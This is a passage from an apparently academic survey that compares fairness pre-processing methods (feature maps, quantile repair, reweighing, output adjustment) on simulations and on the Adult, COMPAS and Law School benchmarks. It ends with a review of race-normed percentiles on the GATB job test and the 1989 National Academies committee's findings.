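Low figures should also be expected when the fair classifier satisfies demographic parity. Khodadadian and colleagues' map to two records, one always accepted and one always rejected, can reproduce such a classifier's decisions. Because equal shares of both groups are accepted, the groups then have identical distributions over the two records. At zero tolerance the figure should be zero, provided that two such records exist. At looser tolerances, the map has to remove whatever difference between the groups the classifier still allows. The published figures fit this pattern,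 since in the first row the standard deviation across the three tolerances is about as large as the average.

The two losses of about 6 points occur where the other requirements don't force equal shares of positive decisions. Hiding the group adds that constraint, which probably explains the losses. Requiring both equal accuracy and equalized odds causes a similar difficulty, and the maps could not fully hide the group on any dataset under that pair of requirements.

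The calculation shows that hiding the group need not harm one fixed, already fair classifier, but it does not reward a map for keeping other information. A data holder who wants to release records for many purposes would need a different calculation that measures the loss for several outcomes, using AUC as well as accuracy.

### A toy experiment with a task-trained map

Sohn and colleagues used invented data to compare their map, which they train together with a prediction model, with geometric and random repair. Half the people belong to group 0 and half to group 1. The single feature x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group 0 and on 1 in group 1. The outcome is a number instead of a yes or no, and apart from a little noise it equals

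$$-\sin x \;\;\text{in group 0}, \qquad \sin x + 2x \;\;\text{in group 1}$$

The simulations used ten generated datasets, each with 4,500 training and 760 test points. Every method was applied at a weak, a medium and a strong setting, and a random forest, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour model were then trained on each version of the data. Plots of squared prediction error against the difference between the groups' average predictions showed that, for all three models, the task-trained map gave a better balance of the two than either repair.

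Because the formulas are known, one can calculate how much of this was avoidable. Always predicting the overall average gives a squared error of about 4.6. Total repair of x moves everyone by 0.5, and by the formula in the previous section, the best achievable error afterwards is about 3.8. The lowest possible error for any prediction with the same distribution in both groups is about 2.3, so feature repair does badly even with a perfect model. In group 1 the outcome rises with x, while in group 0 it falls as x rises over the range that covers most people, so matching people by their rank on x pairs those with high outcomes in one group with those with low outcomes in the other. Reversing the order of x in group 0 before matching would reduce the error to about 2.4, close to the minimum.

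A map trained with the outcome can in principle learn such a reversal, but that is unlikely to explain the result here. Sohn and colleagues capped the average squared change in x at 0.05, a fifth of what total repair needs and far below what a reversal needs. They also let their map change the training outcomes, with caps on the average squared change of 1, 2 and 4. The outcome's variance is about 4.6, so the loosest cap lets the map change the outcomes almost completely. Both repairs left the outcomes unchanged. Most of the map's advantage probably comes from being able to change the outcomes, so the experiment gives little evidence about how feature maps compare on equal terms. The fairness measure also compares only group averages.

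### Planting bias and scoring against the truth

In a third kind of study, researchers start from data they treat as correct, corrupt the training set in a known way, and score the resulting classifiers against the uncorrupted outcomes. The toy data show how this can change the assessment of a map. Suppose the upper half of each group truly has the outcome, but the records wrongly list 60% of group B's positive cases as negative. Only 40% of the people in the upper half of B are then recorded as positive, so a decision tree trained on x accepts the upper half of A and nobody in B. The barycentre map gives the upper halves of both groups the same values. Of the people in those two halves combined, 70% are recorded as positive, so a tree trained on the mapped values accepts all of them.

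| | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree trained on x | 50% | 0% | 90% | 75% |
| Tree trained after the map | 50% | 50% | 85% | 100% |

An evaluator who has only the records would report that fairness cost 5 points of accuracy, when in fact accuracy rose by 25 points.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark, found this pattern in a real school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased outcome labels. Fairness methods trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between accuracy and fairness when scored on those labels, but on the unbiased labels accuracy rose with fairness. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so ranking methods by biased labels alone can favor the wrong method.

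In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) added label bias, measurement bias and historical bias to synthetic data. Their method expresses an assumption about the bias as a short program of probabilistic rules, for example that 10% of people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay a loan are refused one. A classifier learns to predict the true outcome, while the rules convert its predictions into the biased outcomes on record. Measurement bias occurs, for example, when days worked in the past three years are used as a sign of job stability, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. If only the biased feature is available for new applicants, the rules are also used at prediction time to convert it into probabilities for the true value, depending on the applicant's group. This is in effect a group-specific map based on an explicit assumption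 about the bias.

With the correct rules, fairness and accuracy against the unbiased labels both improved, even though the classifier was trained on biased data. But Adriaensen and colleagues generally assume that the true features and outcomes are independent of the group, so the true data satisfy parity by construction and moving towards parity can only help.

Other experiments with deliberately added bias found that fairness methods can fail. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) showed that enforcing parity can do harm if the method ignores differences in label errors between groups, both in theory and in tests with artificially corrupted labels. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) corrupted between 10% and 50% of the training labels on average and kept the test set clean. As the corruption grew, two fairness methods became less accurate and less fair.

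Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, added label bias and under-representation to Adult, COMPAS and other datasets. Many standard fair classifiers degraded severely, and a plain logistic regression trained on data without the added bias often beat them on both accuracy and fairness. Two simple methods held up, neither of which changes anyone's features. Reweighing gives each combination of group and outcome a weight that makes group and outcome independent in the training data. In the Law School dataset, it would count each non-white student who passed 1.23 times and each one who failed 0.40 times. Exponentiated gradient trains a series of classifiers under a fairness constraint and picks among them at random.

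The planted bias need not be large. Ceccon and colleagues flipped a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and found that this affected fairness much more than removing members of that group did. With weak label bias, fairness was better when they left the whole disadvantaged group out of the training data. A map that pools the groups is also meant to let the better-labelled group's records determine the predictions, but it keeps the faulty labels in the training data. If A had been a tenth as large as B in the toy example, only about 45% of the people in the merged upper half would have had positive records, and the new tree would have rejected everyone.

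Recent studies also show that results depend on the type and amount of bias in the data. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares methods on face images with two levels of label bias. In one comparison of five methods, plain training was the most accurate at the lower level, at 84.8%. At the higher level its accuracy fell to 77.0%, while one fairness method reached 78.0% with a slightly smaller parity gap and the other three were less accurate than plain training. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that how reweighing and exponentiated gradient compared varied with the type of planted bias and the classifier. *FairSelect* (2026) combined corrections at several stages of training and found that combinations improved both parity and equalized odds more often than single methods did, and that several combinations kept or improved predictive performance.

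### When the two rise together

*On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 model by Blum and Stangl that starts with unbiased data and then adds label bias and under-representation. Under certain conditions, the best classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint on the biased data is also the best classifier on the original data. This result assumes that the best unconstrained classifier for the original data already treats the groups equally.

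Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues call any distribution with this property ideal, and they look for the ideal distribution closest to a given one. For a single feature that follows a bell curve within each combination of group and outcome, they derive exact conditions for equal true-positive rates across groups, however the two kinds of error are weighted. Both groups must have the same base rate, the same gap between positive and negative cases, measured in standard deviations, and the same ratio of the positives' spread to the negatives' spread.

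Suppose half of each group passes an exam, and a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among both passers and failers in each group. In group A, the feature averages 0 for failers and 2 for passers. In group B, it averages −1 for failers and 0 for passers. The best classifier recognises 84% of passers in A but only 69% in B. Adding 1.5 to the feature for everyone in B gives the groups the same average but changes neither percentage, because the averages for B's passers and failers are still only 1 apart. Raising the feature by 1 for B's passers alone makes the distribution ideal. The best classifier then recognises 84% of passers in both groups, and its error in B falls from 31% to 16%.

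Fairness and accuracy rise together in this case, but the higher accuracy is measured on the altered distribution. The designer has to know who passes in order to move them, and that is unknown for a new applicant. In experiments where researchers plant the bias themselves, the gain is real because they score against outcomes they did not alter.

### Whether real data are distorted in the same way

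The records in the toy example could also be right, meaning that people in the upper half of group B really do have only a 40% chance of the outcome. The training data and classifiers would be exactly the same as before, but the map would lower true accuracy by 5 points instead of raising it by 25. The designer cannot use a simulation to determine which case applies, because the difference lies in how the records came about.

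*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) adds group-dependent label errors to data treated as clean and measures how well correction methods recover the original labels. In another scenario, the original data may also be biased, so the paper also applies a correction method to the test labels. According to the study, such results need careful interpretation because nobody can determine the unbiased labels.

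Estimating the bias rates and the classifier together from the same records does not solve the problem. Adriaensen and colleagues note that several combinations of the two fit the data equally well, and some of those classifiers may be biased. They instead take the rates from outside knowledge or from a small subset with both biased and unbiased labels. Such subsets are scarce. A lender might obtain one by approving a random sample of applicants and recording who repays, but a court cannot easily find out which defendants reoffended without being caught.

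## Comparisons on benchmark datasets

Simulations cannot show which distortions real records contain, so researchers also compare methods on benchmarks, public datasets about real people. They score each method against the recorded outcome, called the label, so the meaning of a result depends on what the label measures.

### What the labels measure

The label in the Adult dataset shows whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which measures pay rather than ability or creditworthiness. If an employer pays a woman less than a man for the same work, the label is still correct, and a model that predicts low pay for her counts as accurate.

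The COMPAS label records whether police re-arrested a defendant within two years, so it reflects policing as well as crime. The positive label means re-arrest, the bad outcome, and black defendants, who receive worse scores, are the larger group. Lazri and colleagues swap the counts of white defendants who were and were not re-arrested, which would make white defendants the group more likely to be re-arrested. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) gives totals for the same number of records that match only the corrected counts.

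The label in the Law School dataset is whether a student passed the bar exam, which is hard to record wrongly. But the data cover only students already admitted to law school, and the features include first-year and cumulative law school grades. An admissions office could not use a model that relies on those grades, because they do not exist when it decides whom to admit.

| Dataset | Positive label | Base rates | Accuracy of giving everyone the same prediction |
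|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 31% men, 11% women | 75.2% |
| COMPAS | New arrest within two years | 52% black, 39% white | 53.0% |
| Law School | Passed the bar exam | 92% white, 72% non-white | 89.0% |

### One map against two training penalties

Lazri and colleagues compared their map, which gives each person the features of someone at the same rank in the whole population, with two methods that continue training the baseline model while penalising unequal scores between groups. One penalty adds up the squared differences between the groups' cumulative score histograms. The other treats each group's scores as a bell curve and compares only the averages and spreads. They tried many penalty strengths and kept the one that brought the score gap closest to the map's. They tested on records the models had not seen and measured accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5.

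With logistic regression, the map closed nearly all of the gap on every dataset.

| | Score gap, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.186 → 0.008 | 84.6% → 81.8% | 0.901 → 0.860 |
| COMPAS | 0.150 → 0.017 | 68.4% → 67.1% | 0.740 → 0.718 |
| Law School | 0.197 → 0.007 | 89.7% → 89.1% | 0.869 → 0.818 |

The map lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on Adult, 1.3 on COMPAS and 0.6 on Law School. The Law School loss is the most serious relative to what the model had contributed. Predicting a pass for everyone in the Law School test data is right 88.86% of the time, and logistic regression was only 0.88 points more accurate. The map removed two thirds of this advantage, compared with about 29% on Adult and 9% on COMPAS. Measured as a share of the model's AUC above 0.5, the value for random guessing, the loss was also largest on Law School,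 at 14%, compared with 10% on Adult and 9% on COMPAS.

The next table averages the losses over logistic regression, a neural network and a support vector machine, using the individual rows that Lazri and colleagues report. Their own accuracy averages for COMPAS and Law School differ because they appear to repeat the logistic regression results.

| Average loss | Map | Histogram penalty | Bell-curve penalty |
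|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy (points) | 2.97 | 2.60 | 3.82 |
| COMPAS, accuracy (points) | 1.82 | 10.17 | 12.31 |
| Law School, accuracy (points) | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Adult, AUC | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| COMPAS, AUC | 0.021 | 0.145 | 0.180 |
| Law School, AUC | 0.049 | 0.144 | 0.207 |

On Law School, every penalised model had an accuracy of 88.86% because each predicted a pass for every student. On COMPAS, the support vector machine with the bell-curve penalty had an accuracy of 52.0%, slightly below that of a rule that gives everyone the same prediction. Its AUC was 0.53, so its scores carried almost no information, which makes a small score gap easy to achieve.

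The map had the advantage of using each test person's group. A penalised model uses only the features, so it can adjust for the group only as far as the features predict it. This would explain why the penalties did much worse on COMPAS than on Adult, since Ceccon and colleagues could predict sex on Adult much more accurately than race on COMPAS. Lazri and colleagues likewise suspect that the COMPAS features are too uniform for a model to distinguish the groups.

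The experiment therefore probably shows the value of knowing the group more than the value of rewriting features. A fairer comparison would use a method with the same information, such as replacing each score with the one at the same rank in the population. Lazri and colleagues did not include that method, and they also left out other feature maps, such as quantile repair or a map to the barycentre. Without score replacement as a comparison, the losses in the table also mix the effect of equalising the scores with the effect of averaging the features of ten partners.

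In the within-group fairness comparison, the map changed the score differences of fewer same-group pairs than either penalty did at similar score gaps, over a wide range of tolerances. Strengthening a penalty always narrowed the score gap but changed the score differences of more pairs. The result is useful but not surprising, since the map and the measure both start from the baseline model's scores.

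### Scoring the data before training a classifier

FairPrep, a benchmark by Oldfield and colleagues, covers four pre-processing methods. Two are maps described in earlier sections, Feldman and colleagues' quantile repair and Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. The other two are reweighing and optimised pre-processing. The latter randomly changes features and outcomes while limiting how much any record can change. The main results describe the data before a classifier is trained, and the table gives the ratio of the two groups' base rates, where 1 means parity.

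| Dataset | Original | Reweighing | Quantile repair | Prototypes | Optimised pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.601 | 0.816 |
| COMPAS | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.906 |
| German credit | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.927 |

Quantile repair has the same figures as the original data because the ratio depends only on the recorded outcomes, which quantile repair doesn't change. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that quantile repair is insufficient on its own, but the ratio would be 0.360 on Adult even after a perfect repair. Reweighing's ratio of 1.000 also follows from the method itself, because its formula sets the weights to make group and outcome independent.

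The prototype method drastically reduced the share of positive labels, from 24% to 10% on Adult and from 53% to 3% on COMPAS. On the German data it labelled everybody a good credit risk, so its perfect ratio there is useless to a lender. Optimised pre-processing kept the overall share within about one percentage point of the original on all three datasets.

Oldfield and colleagues' only results for trained classifiers are for logistic regression on the Adult dataset after reweighing. Decisions were closer to parity across cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99, and balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, stayed about the same. These published results do not show whether a feature map closes the score gap.

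### The group-blind map against other methods

Zhou and Mareček trained random forests on ten random splits of the Adult and COMPAS datasets and compared their map, which treats everyone with the same features alike, with five established methods. They judged each method by F1, a measure of prediction quality, and by the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates.

The group-blind map improved the ratio about as much as the prototype method. It lowered F1 relatively little, and its results varied less between splits. The map to the barycentre made the groups' adjusted features almost identical, but the ratio improved erratically and F1 fell more on Adult. Reject option classification, which changes the model's most uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, was also unstable and lowered F1 a lot on COMPAS.

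The design put the barycentre map at a disadvantage. Zhou and Mareček trained the forest on the original features and mapped only the test records, so the test distribution differed from the training distribution. They suggest that this mismatch caused the drop in F1. Their own map avoids the problem because its target is the original distribution of the whole pool. Retraining the forest on mapped records might have narrowed the difference between the two maps.

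Quantile repair had an effect on COMPAS but none on Adult, probably because Zhou and Mareček had reduced most of Adult's numerical features to five levels to keep the computation manageable. Quantile repair gives everyone in a group with the same value the same new value, so it can change little when most people share a value. In the original data, over 90% of people have capital gains below $100, although the maximum is $99,999.

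Reweighing barely changed the random forests' predictions, but it brought Oldfield and colleagues' logistic regression closer to parity on the same dataset. Differences in data preparation may contribute, but the type of model probably matters too. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) paired each pre-processing method they tested with five kinds of model, and the results varied noticeably between models.

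### Task-trained maps on tables and photographs

Sohn and colleagues tested this variation by training their map for one prediction task and then fitting five kinds of classifier to the mapped data. They used Adult and two tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. The survey tasks were to predict employment and public health insurance, and the groups were people with and without a disability.

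The map generally gave a slightly better balance of AUC and parity than four other pre-processing methods. The method that came closest, which randomises the training outcomes, worked well with a boosting model and a kernel-based linear model but failed with a nearest-neighbour model. Reweighing did well with boosting but less well with the other models. The tests did not include quantile repair or the barycentre map, so it remains unclear whether training a map for the task beats the older transport methods on real records.

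On the insurance task, improving parity lowered the AUC. A neural network had an AUC of 0.725 without a map, and this fell to 0.715, then 0.674, then 0.658 as Sohn and colleagues let the map change each feature more. When they also let the map alter outcomes, the AUCs rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, but they measured these against the altered outcomes, so the higher AUCs don't show how well the model predicts who really has insurance.

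Parity is also a doubtful goal for this task. In the United States, a disability can itself qualify a person for public insurance, so a model that predicts equal coverage for disabled and non-disabled people misses a difference that the law intends. Such a dataset can rank methods by how little accuracy they lose in reaching parity, but it offers little guidance on when to use them.

The effect of a map is visible in photographs of faces. For a smile classifier, Sohn and colleagues' map made men smile more and women less. The share of men classified as smiling rose from 40% to 43%, and the share of women fell from 53% to 51%. For a blond hair classifier, where the aim was equalized odds, the map lightened men's hair and darkened women's. The share of blond men classified correctly rose from 66% to 78%, but the share fell from 94% to 92% for blond women and from 96% to 91% for men who are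 not blond.

The hair experiment also shows the benefit of training the map jointly with a classifier, which appears in a smaller network trained later on the mapped images. Sohn and colleagues measured unfairness by summing the relative differences between each group's rates of correct predictions and the overall rates. At the larger of two limits on how much an image could change, their jointly trained map reduced the smaller network's unfairness by 0.23, from 0.34. The map trained against a frozen classifier raised it by 0.07, with a standard error about as large. The smaller network's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.971 with the jointly trained map and hardly changed with the other.

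### Whether mapping beats adjusting the outputs

Adjusting the scores or the cut-off for each group is much simpler than building a map and, in theory, should do at least as well on a single task. A classifier applied to mapped features still bases its decisions on the original features and the group. If a model's scores already make the best use of both, the best fair adjustment of those scores is at least as accurate as any fair classifier on mapped features.

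*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the largest test of this reasoning on real records. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models, mainly on five tasks from the American Community Survey with 0.6 million to 2.3 million records each. They compared two kinds of pre-processing, three ways of building fairness into training, and ordinary models with no fairness step, running each method fifty times per task with different settings. They aimed for equalized odds between four racial groups and measured violations by the largest difference between any two groups in true-positive or false-positive rates.

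Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were often misleading for two reasons. Researchers compared output adjustment that achieved exact equality with methods that achieved only rough equality, which reduces accuracy less. They also compared methods that started from models of different quality. To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme that finds the best group-specific cut-offs for any permitted level of disparity.

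Unprocessing takes a model that some fairness method produced and chooses new cut-offs for each group to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose a fair model is 78% accurate and an ordinary one is 81% accurate. If unprocessing raises the fair model to only 80%, its scores are weaker than the ordinary model's, and the ordinary model would probably be more accurate when both meet the same fairness limit.

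Cruz and Hardt took the most accurate model for each task after unprocessing and adjusted its cut-offs to reach each level of disparity. The adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level on all the tasks, within the margin of statistical error. The two pre-processing methods had poor trade-offs between accuracy and disparity when used alone. Zemel and colleagues' prototypes reached low disparity only with a large loss of accuracy.

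On two of the five tasks, the most accurate model was a boosting model trained after a pre-processing method had removed the data's linear correlation with race. Cruz and Hardt explain such cases by saying that the method happened to produce better scores. Rewriting the features can therefore help a little even when the designer later corrects disparity by adjusting the model's outputs.

Islam and colleagues compared 13 methods and several variants, and also found practical advantages for output adjustment. It was generally the fastest approach, handled errors in the training data best and worked with any kind of model. Pre-processing tended to be slow with many features and often missed its fairness target when the training data contained errors. But they concluded that output adjustment is too simple to balance accuracy and fairness well. Cruz and Hardt's results weaken that conclusion,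 at least for census-type records and equalized odds, because their linear programme gives output adjustment the flexibility it seemed to lack.

However, Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds, not equal score distributions, and neither of their pre-processing methods was a quantile or transport map. They also left out images and text, where a model's scores may be further from the best possible. The case against using maps for demographic parity on tabular data rests on the theoretical argument and on analogy with these results.

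The remaining argument for maps is mostly organisational. Both approaches require each applicant's group membership, but with a map one data holder can adjust the records once for several model builders. Johndrow and Lum also argue for adjusting the data when a protected characteristic varies continuously, such as parental income. Selecting the top few per cent of each group requires cutting income into bands, which unfairly disadvantages people at the edge of a band. Their regression-based adjustment needs no bands and can protect several characteristics at once.

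A lender with one model and one outcome gets none of these benefits, so its only reason to use a map would be better accuracy. The benchmarks give no good reason to expect a map to be more accurate than adjusting the scores.

### Weaknesses shared by the benchmarks

Results on the same dataset are often not comparable between papers. Before any correction, Lazri and colleagues' neural network had an AUC of 0.908 on Adult, and Sohn and colleagues' had 0.879. This difference of 0.029 comes from choices about data preparation and training, and it is larger than the 0.026 difference between Lazri and colleagues' map and their histogram penalty with the same kind of model. Oldfield and colleagues cite earlier work in which such small choices substantially changed reported results.

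The datasets are also weak. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement bias and label leakage in it (some features contain information about the outcome they are supposed to predict). They also avoided the German credit data, which has 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975 and errors that make it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately. FairPrep includes both datasets.

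Another complaint, from Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) in *BiMi Sheets*, is that new methods are usually compared with a small set of older ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. They doubt that a general leaderboard is possible, because the right definition of fairness depends on the setting. A map that performs best under demographic parity may be the wrong choice in a hospital that needs equal true-positive rates.

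### When the labels share the distortion

The most serious problem for feature maps is that a correct map looks less accurate when the labels share the features' distortion, as in the simulations with planted bias. This problem would remain even with better datasets and competing methods, because a benchmark has no undistorted labels to reveal the error.

COMPAS shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that about 52% of both black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended, and that the police caught every black reoffender but only three quarters of the white ones. The re-arrest rates would then be about 52% and 39%, matching the actual records. A classifier that predicted reoffending perfectly would be marked wrong on the 13% of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested, so its measured accuracy across both groups would be about 95% instead of 100%.

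Logistic regression lost 1.3 points on COMPAS after Lazri and colleagues' mapping, which is well within this range. The drop could reflect a real loss of predictive information, or it could come from scoring better predictions against biased records, and the benchmark cannot distinguish the two.

Johndrow and Lum's results on data from the same county have the same ambiguity. After their adjustment, the AUC was 0.71, about the same as the 0.70 of the commercial COMPAS tool, which also uses a long questionnaire. Among people who were not re-arrested, the adjustment cut the share wrongly flagged to 18% for black defendants and raised it to 22% for white and 19% for Hispanic defendants. This narrowed the range of the three rates from 12–24% to 18–22%, though equalising them was not the aim.

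After the adjustment, the share of defendants the model flagged who had a new arrest on record rose from 71% to 75% among black defendants and fell from 67% to 63% among white defendants. If the arrest records are accurate, the adjusted model overstates the risk of white defendants and understates that of black defendants. But if white reoffenders were only 84% as likely to be arrested as black reoffenders, the two flagged groups would have reoffended at the same rate. Johndrow and Lum put little weight on accuracy figures because they regard the arrest records as biased.

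This defence is much weaker for Law School, where the label reliably records whether a student passed the bar exam. For someone who wants to predict bar passage, the fall in AUC from 0.869 to 0.818 is a real loss. Some of the difference between the groups' features could still be distortion, such as an admission test that understates non-white students' ability, but a map that removes the whole difference also removes the part that helps to predict who passes.

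On Adult, how to interpret the map's 2.7-point loss depends on the purpose of the score. A lender who wants to know what applicants earn has an accurate label, so the loss is a real drop in performance. An employer who uses income as a sign of ability has a label that includes any past discrimination in pay, so part of the loss may come from removing its effect.

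## Group-specific adjustment in job tests and medicine

Public institutions were converting measurements by group decades before anyone proposed doing so for a classifier. Feldman and colleagues remark that their quantile repair resembles selection practices that had recently received legal scrutiny, such as the Texas Top 10% Rule, under which the University of Texas admits the top tenth of every high school class in the state. Like quantile repair, the rule uses rank within a group, but the groups are schools instead of races. It therefore narrows a racial gap only to the extent that schools are segregated. If every school had the same racial mix, the rule would admit about the same mix of students as a statewide ranking.

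Feldman and colleagues also use data from Ricci v. DeStefano, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a firefighters' promotion exam. The city had thrown out the results because of their racial disparity, and the Court held that doing so itself discriminated against the majority group. Feldman and colleagues call this a circularity that any repair has to address.

Three other cases are better documented: a job test that the US government scored by race in the 1980s, a kidney function estimate that laboratories multiplied by a fixed factor for black patients, and lung tests that doctors interpreted using separate norms for each race. All three adjust single measurements by a published rule, without machine learning, so they can't show how well a map handles ten features at once or how a retrained classifier responds to it. But they also use a group-specific map whose results depend on the sample used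 to estimate each group's distribution, and they raise the same doubt about whether people with equal adjusted values are really alike.

### Percentiles by race on a job test

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) is a set of cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor tests. The US Employment Service supplied it to state job offices, which refer job seekers to employers. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989), an office combined an applicant's results into five scores, one for each family of jobs. It then converted each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group, which was black, Hispanic or other. Offices referred people in order of these percentiles and reported the percentiles to employers without naming the group.

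In the notation of quantile repair, the percentile is F_s(x), and the shared target is an even spread from 1 to 100. In one job family, a percentile of 70 meant a raw score of 283 for a black applicant and 327 for a white one. In another, according to Gottfredson's critical 1994 account, *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a raw score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic one and 38 for anyone else.

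Gottfredson, an education researcher at the University of Delaware, traces the practice to a 1980 decision by the Employment Service. The Service had concluded from its research that the test predicted performance in virtually all jobs. But on average, black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The Service feared that employers would avoid a test that exposed them to lawsuits over unequal results. It chose percentiles within groups because, among methods that refer equal shares of each group, this one loses the least predictive power.

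The Justice Department later threatened to sue the Service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the two agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

### What the 1989 review found

The committee estimated that the test's correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance averaged 0.30 and fell between 0.20 and 0.40 for about 90% of the jobs studied. A correlation of 0.30 is modest. Someone at the 16th percentile on the test would have a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile would have a 62% chance.

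It found that a single prediction equation for everyone slightly overstated black applicants' performance, if anything. The difference in scores therefore predicted a difference in ratings, although a much smaller one. If the correlation between test scores and performance is 0.3, a gap of one standard deviation on the test implies a gap of 0.3 standard deviations in performance. Portland State University's course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* puts the observed gap in performance at about 0.3 to 0.4.

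Within-group percentiles remove the whole test gap, so a black and a white applicant with the same percentile differ by about 0.3 standard deviations in expected performance. The adjustment therefore fails the condition for a lossless map and discards some predictive information. The only evidence for this is supervisors' ratings, and the committee acknowledged that supervisors may be biased.

It still recommended adjusting the scores, because of who bears the test's errors. Its example is a study of 136 carpenters who were already employed, divided by arbitrary cut-offs on test scores and job performance.

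| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor workers | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Half of the black carpenters with good ratings failed the test, compared with 15% of the white ones. Among carpenters with poor ratings, 17% of the black carpenters and 45% of the white ones passed. Under the equalized odds comparison, the test therefore disadvantages black workers. But among those who passed, 38% of the black carpenters and 13% of the white ones had poor ratings, so an employer who treats a pass as meaning the same thing in both groups will overrate the black carpenters. Both results are correct, and they differ because 78% of the white carpenters but only 36% of the black ones had good ratings.

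The committee gave more weight to the good workers who were rejected. In its judgment, fairness required at least that "the inadequacies of the technology should not fall more heavily" on groups already burdened by discrimination.

That principle leads to a partial adjustment. Let m be the test gap and r the correlation between test and performance. If one prediction line fits both groups, their average performance differs by rm. Among workers who perform equally well, this explains r × rm of the test gap and leaves

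$$(1 - r^2)\,m$$

Adding this amount to each minority score gives equally good workers the same distribution of scores in each group. The amount would be zero for a perfect test, but at r = 0.3 it is 91% of the gap, so the partial adjustment is nearly as large as the full one.

The committee then compared rules for referring applicants. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 within each group, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, and an applicant pool that is 30% minority. Each rule refers the top 20% of majority applicants.

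| Referral rule | Correlation of score with performance | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.22 | 4% |
| Within-group percentile | 0.20 | 20% |
| Partial adjustment, (1 − r²)m | 0.20 | 19% |

The loss is larger if the test overstates black workers' performance. Using percentiles then lowers the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18 and raises minority referrals from 3% to 18%. The committee considered such losses trivial when an employer takes one applicant in three, but much larger when there are ten or twenty candidates for each opening. The older practice of referring people at random above a minimum score did worse than either adjustment on both measures.

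The committee also rejected choosing test questions on which groups differ least, which is similar to deleting features that differ between groups. After a legal settlement in 1984, Illinois assembled its insurance licensing exams from questions on which black and white candidates differed least. Over three years the score gap shrank only modestly, and the committee expected choosing questions this way to make the exam a worse measure for both groups.

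### Weak norms and missing evidence

The Service had estimated each group's distribution from the samples it had, mostly of people already in jobs rather than applicants. The National Academies committee's chapter *Central Recommendations* describes them as convenience samples and calls the data on Native Americans particularly weak. When the committee applied the percentile rule to workers in 72 jobs, with a cut-off that accepted half of the non-minority workers, it accepted a median of 55% of the minority workers. The map overshot equal acceptance rates because the norms did not fit the workers being ranked.

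Part of the overshoot came from pooling jobs. In the committee's example, majority applicants score 6 points higher than minority applicants in each of two jobs. Minority applicants are more common in the job where both groups score lower, so pooling the jobs gives a gap of 7. A machine-learning map that estimates one distribution per group across several kinds of applicant would have the same problem.

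The committee also objected to reporting the percentiles alone. Applicants did not learn that the tables differed by race, which the committee called deceptive, and employers could wrongly assume that equal percentiles meant equal raw scores or equal expected performance. A lender's compliance team would create the same risk if it passed on only mapped features. The committee wanted offices to report both the within-group percentile, with the group named, and the chance of above-average performance, computed without regard to race. For applicants at the 50th percentile of their own group, that chance would be 40% if they were black and 50% if they were white.

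White applicants with higher raw scores lost referrals under the percentile rule. To avoid that, the committee suggested referring everyone who qualified under either ranking. In its example, an employer who asked for four candidates would see six. This protects white applicants' referrals but not their chances of being hired, since the number of jobs stays the same.

The committee found too few controlled studies to determine whether the system had produced the expected improvements, so its figures for gains and losses are calculations, like those in the previous sections.

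### The critics and the ban

Gottfredson argues that the committee presented a political preference as a scientific finding. She estimated what would happen if the carpenters' scores were adjusted until good black and good white workers passed at similar rates. Of the black carpenters who had failed, six of the eight good workers would pass, but so would 12 of the 24 poor ones. The test would classify 58% of the black carpenters correctly instead of 71%, and 55% of the black carpenters who passed would be poor workers. She adds that the adjustment mainly helps the highest-scoring black applicants, because offices refer people in order of score, even though the committee justified it by the low scorers whom the test wrongly rejects.

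These objections hold for the carpenters, but the carpenters are an extreme case. Their gap in test scores is about 1.25 standard deviations and their gap in good ratings is 42 percentage points, far larger than the committee found typical. The sample of 45 black workers is also small.

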